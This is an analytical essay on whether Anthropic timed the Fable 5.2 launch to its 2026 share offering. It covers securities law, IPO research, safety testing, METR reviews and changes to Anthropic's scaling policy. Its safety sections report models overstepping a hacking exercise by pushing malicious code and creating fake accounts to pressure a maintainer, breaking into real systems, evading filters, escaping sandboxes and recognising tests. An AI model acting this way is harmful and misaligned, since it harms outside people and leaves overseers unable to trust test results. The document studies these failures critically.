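Some evidence suggests that Anthropic used Fable 5.2 in its roadshow. CFi.CN's *Anthropic IPO材料更新 Fable5.2提效降价打开新空间* (2026), published on 14 November, summarises what it describes as the latest roadshow materials. They reportedly gave a long-term target of more than 35% for the adjusted operating margin, up from 15% in the third quarter, and a target of 45–50% of revenue for computing costs, down from 58%. More than half of the Fortune 500 were paying customers, but they spent on average less than 0.1% of their budgets on Anthropic's products.

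The same summary then reports Fable 5.2's 20% price cut, its 30% higher speed and its cost per task, which is about half that of Opus 5.5. It is unclear whether these facts came from the roadshow or the launch announcement. The summary also gives October's annualised revenue as $8.1 billion, when the correct figure was about $81 billion. It is therefore only weak evidence that investors heard about the model from Anthropic.

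Anthropic probably presented the new model at its roadshow, because investors about to pay for the company's future growth would ask about its newest product and the company would want to answer. Doing so would not have removed the protection for the original launch. Under Rule 169, a company can publish product information for customers and separately repeat the same facts to investors, as long as the repeated version follows the rules for offers. If Anthropic did present the model at the roadshow, it presumably thought the news would help sell shares, but that does not show that it chose the launch date for that reason.

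### Whether the models entered the prospectus

The simplest way to tell investors about the new models would have been to describe them in the prospectus. Anthropic amended it twice between the launch and the sale, in the version with the price range and in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. Neither amendment's cover names Fable or Mythos, but prospectus covers deal with share classes, voting rights and price, and would not normally name a product.

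According to the amendments' covers, the risk factors begin on page 27 of the 2 November version, page 29 of the 10 November version and page 30 of the 17 November version. The part before them, where a company usually summarises its business and the offering, had therefore grown by about two pages by the day after the launch and by another page a week later. New text on Fable 5.2 could account for some of this growth, as could October's revenue, the price range or the share counts that Anthropic had previously left blank.

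Rijo reported that Anthropic's amendment of 2 November added text on AI safety along with the third-quarter results. Adding a paragraph about a new model would have been just as routine.

Anthropic is not known to have filed a free writing prospectus about the models, which fits with it having treated the launch as product news. The filings would be more revealing if they described the launch as a reason to expect faster growth. A plain description of the product would show only that Anthropic had kept its prospectus up to date.

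### The duty to inform investors before they buy

Section 5 discourages publicity, but other parts of the Securities Act penalise a company for leaving out important facts. Under section 12(a)(2), a buyer can sue a seller whose prospectus or oral statements misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The seller is not liable if it shows that it did not know of the problem and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. The US Supreme Court set out the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976): a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information available.

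Under Rule 159, the information a seller gives a buyer has to be complete by the time the buyer is committed to the purchase. Courts ignore anything that arrives later. If an investor's order became binding on the evening of 18 November and the company sent a correction on the 20th, the correction would not help the company, even if the investor received it before paying.

If Anthropic had sold shares on the 18th and released a new flagship model on the 20th, investors could therefore have complained that the prospectus described a product and a price list that the company was about to replace. The price cut would have been the most awkward part. If Fable still brought in about a tenth of revenue, as payments data from the summer suggest, a 20% cut would cost about 2% of revenue, or $1.6 billion a year on a run-rate of $81 billion, until customers bought more. A court might not consider that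 sum material for a company of Anthropic's size, but a careful lawyer would avoid the risk.

The same reasoning applies to the risk that the government would restrict the model, as it had restricted Fable 5 in June. If Anthropic had launched the model after the share sale and the government had restricted it within days, buyers would have asked what the company knew when it sold them the shares. Launching on 9 November left nine days for problems to appear before investors were committed to buying.

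A seller takes less legal risk by withholding good news than by withholding bad news. Investors who buy before a successful launch have, if anything, paid too little, so they have no loss to sue over. The existing owners lose instead, including the co-founders who sold shares in the offering. The duty to disclose therefore explains an early release of the price cut and the risks better than an early release of the benchmark scores.

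The law also did not require Anthropic to release the model before the sale. It could have described version 5.2 in the prospectus and launched it in December, although that would have told competitors what was coming and probably led customers to delay purchases. It could also have launched during the roadshow, but then it might have had to send investors an updated prospectus and give them time to read it. By launching on Monday the 9th, Anthropic could describe the model in the prospectus that investors received when the roadshow opened on the 10th. This is a practical reason for the date that is unrelated to raising the share price, though the date would have suited a company that wanted to impress investors equally well.

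Some critics thought Anthropic had told investors too little. Scherer's main complaints in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (2026) were that nobody had formally audited the 2026 results and that nearly $900 billion of spending commitments appeared in footnotes. The SEC let the registration take effect 16 days after the article came out, but it did not thereby endorse the company or the launch, because its review covers whether a company has made the required disclosures. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that claiming the agency has approved the shares is a criminal offence.

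### Studies of companies about to sell shares

Researchers have found that companies often change their behaviour before they sell shares. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000), Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm compared each of about 40 listed US companies that sold new shares with a similar company that did not. They counted the companies' public statements and followed their share prices.

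Companies that sold shares began to publish much more about six months before the offering, especially information that managers could choose whether to release. The increase was generally largest where existing shareholders were also selling. Companies did not make more forward-looking statements, which securities law discouraged. Shares in companies that had sharply increased their publicity rose before the offering, fell heavily when it was announced and continued to do badly afterwards. Shares in companies that had kept their publicity steady fell only slightly at the announcement. Lang and Lundholm concluded that some of the extra publicity was probably hype and that it may have let companies sell shares at a better price.

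Anthropic's record looks a little like this pattern. It released nine models in the six months before it priced its shares, up from four in the previous six, and its co-founders sold shares in the offering. But a model takes far more work than a press release, and the whole industry was releasing models quickly that year. Unlike Anthropic, the companies in the study were also already listed, so Lang and Lundholm could see how investors reacted to their publicity. Their findings make it more believable that a company would time good news for a share sale, but they cannot show that Anthropic did.

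Chemmanur and Yan's *Product Market Advertising and New Equity Issues* (2009) is closer to the present case because it deals with product publicity and includes companies selling shares for the first time. It begins with a mathematical model in which managers know more than outsiders about both the quality of their product and the value of their company. A company with a poor product would find it harder to earn back the cost of heavy advertising, so advertising can signal quality to customers and investors at once. The model predicts that companies will advertise more when they plan to sell shares, and that advertising can partly replace underpricing, which means selling shares for less than they are likely to fetch on the market.

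Chemmanur and Yan found support for both predictions in data on US share offerings. Their findings are a reason to expect more product publicity around listings even without deception, because in their model investors learn something true from the advertising. A launch may be an even better signal than an advertisement, because customers can try the AI model themselves.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on the first day, close to the long-run US average of just under 20% in figures kept by the finance professor Jay Ritter. So there is no sign that the launch had replaced the usual discount, but one company's first-day gain depends on too many other things to test the prediction about underpricing.

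Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) is about what happens after a listing. Bernstein studied US companies that filed for a listing between 1985 and 2003, comparing about 1,500 that went public with about 300 that withdrew. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the stock market falls soon after they file, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing to separate the effect of going public from existing differences between the companies, which would make a simple comparison misleading.

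Going public did not much change how many patents the companies produced, but later inventors cited those patents roughly 40% less often. Many of the companies' best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less important work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying outside technology.

These results suggest a concern for the years after Anthropic's listing, although patents are a poor measure of progress at a company whose main products are AI models. They have no bearing on whether Anthropic timed a launch before its listing. A proper test of that, following Bernstein's method, would need a group of AI companies with models almost ready, some of which completed their listings and others of which withdrew because the market fell. Far too few AI companies have tried to list for anyone to run such a test.

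### Other AI companies' launches before listing

Less than a year earlier, two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had each released a new model 17 days before listing in Hong Kong. They listed on consecutive days in January 2026.

| Company | Model and launch date | First day of trading | Days between | Days since the previous model in the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7, 22 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 17 | 83 |
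| MiniMax | M2.1, 23 December 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 17 | 57 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 10 | 69 |

Both Chinese companies presented their models mainly as improvements for programming. If each had released models at the interval in the last column regardless of its listing, the chance of a launch in the final 17 days would have been about 20% for Zhipu and 30% for MiniMax. The chance of both launching in that window would have been about 6%, which might suggest that AI companies like to launch a model before they sell shares.

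But that calculation assumes the two launches were independent, and they almost certainly were not. Zhipu and MiniMax compete for the same developers, and they launched one day apart. In February they did so again, just before the Chinese New Year holiday, with Zhipu releasing GLM-5 on the 11th and MiniMax releasing M2.5 on the 12th. Both companies had already listed by then, so these launches could not have raised their offering prices. Competition and holidays seem to explain the February launches, and they could explain the December ones too.

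The two companies are also well known as examples because their launches came so close to their listings. A fair comparison would include every AI developer that went public, whether or not it released anything beforehand. The two companies sold their shares under Hong Kong's rules, so their launches don't show what American lawyers would have advised.

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is a less useful comparison. It also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, so a new version of xAI's Grok model would matter less to its share price than Fable does to Anthropic's. Its listing does, however, affect how to read one headline about Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* reported on 9 June that SpaceX was due to start trading that Friday, three days after Fable 5 came out. The "potential record IPO" in the headline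 may therefore have been SpaceX's. If so, the headline is not an early example of the press linking a Fable launch to Anthropic's own share sale.

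## Safety testing before the release

The published record shows no sign that Anthropic skipped a stage of safety testing before releasing Fable 5.2. If the company had rushed the release, the signs would most likely appear in these tests. Anthropic tested version 5.2 on much the same subjects as version 5.1 and added a few. Several reviewers thought its conclusions went further than its evidence, but most of their objections apply equally to its earlier models.

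### The scope and length of the tests

Anthropic published the system card with the models. Franzen's article, published within an hour of the launch, cited the card's costs per task, and Mowshowitz had posted a long review by 11 November. The system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are also dated the day each model launched.

The June card looks like the more hurried document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 opens with a list of corrections the company made two days after the launch. The company had printed "Mythos" instead of "Fable" on figures in three sections and named the wrong effort setting for one result. These errors were small, and Anthropic made them five months before its shares began trading.

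Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It covers severe risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the model's safety when it works as an agent, its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), its welfare and its capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used the final version of the model unless it noted otherwise.

Judging by the section numbers in Mowshowitz's review, the 5.2 card follows the same order. Four of its subjects had no heading of their own in September: impossible tasks, publishing harmful content to public software registries, escapes from sandboxes (closed test environments), and testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Headings don't show how thorough the tests were, but a company short of time would be more likely to drop subjects than add them.

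The length of the testing is harder to establish. Version 5.1's training data ran to June 2026, so the rest of its training and the tests on the final version took about three months at most. Version 5.2 came out ten weeks after 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's engineers used it before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This suggests a substantial period of internal use, though the migrations may not have taken long, since the model can write an operating system in eight days.

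Anthropic described similar stages for Fable 5 in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn said that the model had gone through internal safety evaluations, attacks by Anthropic's own staff and adversarial tests by outsiders. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how easily hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack a model.

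### Findings on weapons and misalignment

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts whose skills are needed to develop a new one. Anthropic decided that version 5.2 did not reach CB-2.

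In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on a research problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of the 16 on the rare earths problem said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that matching the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overrate how new its ideas were and to cite papers that had little relevance to the problem.

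Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on CB-2 but wanted to know what result would have crossed the threshold. If a company sets no number in advance, it has to decide each time whether a higher score is high enough, and a financial interest such as the listing could influence that decision without affecting the tests.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating for version 5.2.

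Anthropic has released models with known faults before. Its staff found that version 5.1 worked around safety filters or overstated what a user had authorised in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they monitored. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic described both problems in the September card and released the model anyway, so similar admissions in November would not by themselves indicate that it rushed the release.

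Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to check whether the model treats a situation as a test and lets this shape its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. This result casts some doubt on the other test results. cheema objected that Anthropic had offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

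A model's ability to recognise tests could considerably distort their results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.65% if it recognises 35% of the tests, but 0.57% if it recognises 43%. The model will then look safer, although its behaviour outside the tests has not changed. The error could also go the other way, if a model misbehaves more when it thinks nothing real is at stake.

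The table compares version 5.2 with the two strongest models Anthropic had released that September. The verdicts on Opus 5.5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the verdicts on version 5.2 come from Mowshowitz's review, and the last row comes from cheema.

| | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 1 September | 22 September | 9 November |
| Weapons threshold CB-2 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
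| Risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Low | Low | Low |
| Effect on the pace of AI research | In line with current trends | No sustained doubling due to AI | Threshold not crossed |
| Transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice | 35% | 36% | 43% |

### The British incident and METR's October review

The UK AI Security Institute had a particular reason to test the new model, because Mythos 5 had gone beyond the bounds of a hacking exercise the institute gave it that summer. Mythos 5 had internet access during the exercise, and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, its actions outside the exercise affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

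Anthropic had separately disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems from a badly configured test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic published it on 31 August, while still analysing the incidents, and released Fable 5.1 the next day. That launch looks hastier in this respect than the launch of Fable 5.2, which came 17 days after Anthropic published its analysis of the British incident on 23 October.

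The institute also replayed the scenario with newer Claude models and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, but they more often said that they were in a test. This is the same difficulty cheema raised about Anthropic's own audit.

METR had meanwhile examined the reasoning behind Anthropic's "low" rating. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage from known kinds of misalignment.

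In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

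METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

An argument that depends on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic released a more capable model 20 days after the review. The 5.2 card presented the misalignment risk as an update to Anthropic's earlier assessment, so METR's criticisms of the old rating can also be made of the new one. This is probably the best argument that the launch was premature, but it also applies to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, because Anthropic relied on the August report when it released them too.

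### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

On 5 November, four days before the launch, METR published a much closer study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The study did not assess whether Fable 5.2 was safe to release, but reporters still connected it to the launch. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quoted TechCrunch's remark that this was Anthropic's first new model since the study appeared.

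METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with an effort equal to about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data included employee surveys and scores for unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

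METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this conclusion mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

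The estimate depends a good deal on method, and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to the tests. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's models were close to the maximum score on more and more of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

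METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. On the morning of the launch, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away, meaning that AI systems would build their own successors.

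METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the assessment themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have allowed readers to reach a firm conclusion.

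Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the change. An unflattering result would have been unwelcome just before a share sale, but a company would also normally hide this information from competitors.

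### The warning threshold and the withheld research skills

METR published a second document on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

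Anthropic had written in its September card for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. METR's central estimate is just below that level. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). At the same share, AI alone would double the pace if the total pace reached 2.25 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2), and that figure is well within METR's confidence interval.

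Mowshowitz objected to this decision more strongly than to anything else in the 5.2 card's sections on severe risks, under a heading that accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. Announcing that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have complicated the roadshow that opened the next day, but Anthropic had taken the same position on Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier, before its prospectus was public. In May, more than three weeks before Anthropic submitted its confidential draft to the SEC, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

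Anthropic said it had held back training in the research skills that would most directly speed up AI development. The index behind METR's estimate is a poor way to check this, because a combined score can rise while one skill stays the same. A better check would compare the model's gains on AI research with its gains on unrelated work, such as reading charts, where Fable's score rose from 44.8% to 73.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. If holding back the training worked, the model should have improved much less on the research skills. The best evidence would be a comparison with a copy of the model that had received the training.

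Anthropic also advertises Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research. According to its product page, the model can run experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, and can raise machine-learning scores "without much pushing". The company's claim that it held back some skills could still be true if those were different skills, such as choosing which questions to study. Either way, a company that wanted only to impress investors would have had little reason to make its most expensive model less useful, unless it thought they would value the restraint.

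### What the tests imply about the launch date

Even perfect test results would not show why Anthropic chose 9 November. It could have finished every test by the start of the month, then picked the 9th because the roadshow would open the next day. The results would be the same as if it had released the model as soon as it was ready. Gaps in the testing would not prove a link to the listing either, because a company may also rush its tests to keep up with OpenAI, or may lack good tests for a new kind of risk.

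A test that Anthropic ran in June and September but skipped in November would be more revealing. The computing-power check it dropped that autumn was not such a test, because it concerned the company's priorities, not Fable 5.2's readiness.

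## Commercial pressure in Anthropic's rules, governance and later decisions

The final say on whether Fable 5.2 was safe to release belonged to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-founder, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's rules on catastrophic risk. They could have delayed the launch for almost any safety reason, but no rule required a gap between a launch and a share sale. In February, more than eight months before the launch, Anthropic had replaced its firmest promise to pause with a weaker one.

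### Who could delay a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is a set of voluntary rules. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, applied when Fable 5.2 came out. Under this version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's specialists write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the development and release plans that depend on it.

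The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, usually hear of the decision afterwards. They have to approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with competitors. For example, if a rival already sells a model that helps attackers nearly as much as Anthropic's would, Anthropic could argue that its own model adds little danger, even if the total danger is high. Anthropic probably didn't need this approval for version 5.2, because it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low in absolute terms.

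The policy sets few conditions for a single launch. Anthropic has to publish a risk analysis of a new model if it is significantly more capable than any model covered by an earlier published analysis. The 5.2 system card, which updated the August assessment, appears to meet this requirement. Anthropic also has to maintain its protections against people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. These include filters for dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

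Unready filters would therefore have been a reason to delay the launch. But the policy has no minimum testing period, and Anthropic did not have to publish a new Risk Report until February. Once the work was done, Amodei and the officer could choose any launch date. Employees could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, but it did not prohibit launching a model the day before a roadshow.

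### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it wrote that it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under this commitment, Anthropic had to stop if it could not make a model safe enough, even if competitors such as OpenAI or Google carried on.

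| Version | Date | Change most relevant to releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the promise of adequate safeguards; full assessments at least every six months instead of every three |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; drops the unconditional promise |
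| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy does not list |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside review of a Risk Report |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the strictest safety standards in the second group and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

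In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Neither is likely to arise often, because the leading companies are usually too close together for the first and one careless competitor is enough to rule out the second. In every other case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

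*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, presents the change as a commercial decision. It describes the 2023 promise as the only part of the policy that could stop the company. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made that promise, and private investors valued it at $965 billion three months after version 3.0. The post also points out that Anthropic first raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, then filed to go public, and only then warned that the technology might be becoming too dangerous to keep building.

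Anthropic gives a different reason, which it calls a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

Both sides can use that admission. Anthropic gave up the promise before any competitor had made it hard to keep, which looks bad for a company that had won trust by making it. But changing a rule openly in advance is better than breaking it under pressure. The rise in valuation is weak evidence of commercial pressure, since Anthropic's value grew so fast that almost any revision would have followed a large increase.

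The main difficulty in judging Anthropic's motive is that its commercial interest and its stated reason lead to the same rule. A company would want the freedom to continue whether it feared leaving the field to careless rivals or losing customers. Anthropic rewrote the policy 97 days before it submitted its confidential draft prospectus, so it may already have had a listing in mind. But the new rule would have suited the company almost as well if it had stayed private.

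### The research threshold and the roadshow

Version 3.4 sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI makes two years of normal progress in one year and automated research is plausibly a major reason. If better chips, more spending and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, the doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

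Anthropic published three statements about this threshold between 2 and 10 November. In the first amendment to its prospectus, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card of 9 November, it wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the second amendment, filed the next morning, it said that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

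Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this because its threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. METR's central estimate of the current pace was also just short of a doubling.

Anthropic released the model one day and announced the next that it had crossed a danger threshold. The timing looks convenient, but announcing this on 8 November would not have blocked the launch under the policy. At this threshold Anthropic plans to keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, work on much stronger security, and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. None of these is a condition for releasing a model that does not itself cross the threshold.

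Anthropic did not hide from investors that AI was progressing at twice the normal speed. They could read the news on the morning the roadshow opened. Anthropic had a legal reason to tell them, because it had a duty to disclose important facts. The news may also have been less damaging to the offering than it sounds, since a fund manager could take progress that alarms a safety researcher as a reason to buy the shares.

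The July revision made the threshold harder to reach. It clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was making research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress was steady or slowing. The timing might also look suspicious, since Anthropic made the revision five weeks after submitting the confidential draft, but four months later the company announced that it had reached the threshold.

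### Protection from shareholders

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes three protections against shareholder pressure. The first is its status as a public benefit corporation. Directors could defend a costly launch delay by citing their duty to the public, but that duty doesn't require them to delay. They could defend a prompt launch just as easily, because the company's stated purpose includes developing advanced AI.

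The second is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to be experts in fields such as AI safety and public policy. The Trust holds a special class of stock that has no financial value but generally lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The Trust cannot postpone a launch itself. It would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule Amodei. That might change the company's strategy over several months, but it is too slow to stop a launch planned for the following Monday. The Trust also has the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but this is also too slow because reviewers have 30 days to comment.

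The third is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. It belongs to a company whose first members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the president. Even if every other stockholder wanted faster launches and voted together, they would have only 49.9%. The share carries no right to profits and no vote on the directors chosen by the Trust.

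The special share did not yet exist on 9 November, because Anthropic planned to issue it immediately before completing the offering. It would have made little difference anyway, because investors who think a company is too slow or too cautious before an offering can put pressure on it without votes, by ordering fewer shares or offering a lower price. None of the three protections prevents that.

After the listing, the governance arrangements mainly protect the founders' freedom to decide. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thought the Trust looked well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Shareholders cannot stop the founders from delaying a model, and the Trust may be unable to stop them from releasing one early.

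### Warnings about caution and competition

The prospectus also warned investors that Anthropic's caution could cost them money. Mowshowitz's commentary discusses this under headings including "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits" and "We're Too Safety". Such warnings protect a company that later gives up sales, because investors cannot easily claim they weren't warned. They would have given Anthropic some legal protection if it had postponed Fable 5.2, even during the offering.

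But companies list almost every danger they can think of in this part of a prospectus, so the warnings are weak evidence of how often Anthropic would accept such a loss. Mowshowitz thought that in the document Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors.

The prospectus also warned about the opposite risk. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This is a stronger reason to move quickly than the listing, which lasts only a few months. A company that believes it must automate its own research to survive is under pressure to release and use better models for as long as the race continues.

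### The call for pacing

Two months before the launch, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

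A reader who knew only that sentence would reasonably think the launch of a much stronger model contradicted it. CNBC asked Dianne Penn, the head of product management who had explained the June release, about this. She replied, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

Penn's answer matches Amodei's essay, which said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm this. The essay proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only one of them without waiting for others, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like that of employees. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then agreements between governments, required cooperation from others. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026),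 Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

So the launch did not break a specific promise, but it is harder to reconcile with the essay's general message. In the two months after the essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, a faster rate than its average of one model every 21 days since late May. Most of the work on these models was probably well advanced by September, so their release dates are a poor test of whether the company had begun to slow its research. Still, Anthropic had not publicly delayed any model by 9 November, and Penn did not specify in that answer what the company was doing more slowly.

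Requiring outsiders to confirm that a company has taken enough time is a stricter test. METR gave partial confirmation for Anthropic's July models, which preceded Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It agreed that the risk from those models was low but thought the company's evidence was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

The launch was also only loosely connected to Amodei's first worry. A model can speed up AI research inside Anthropic as soon as researchers there have access to it, even if customers cannot buy it. Keeping Fable 5.2 off the market while using Mythos 5.2 in the laboratory would have reduced Anthropic's sales without slowing that research much. A public release has more effect on misuse, and on competition because it pushes rivals to respond.

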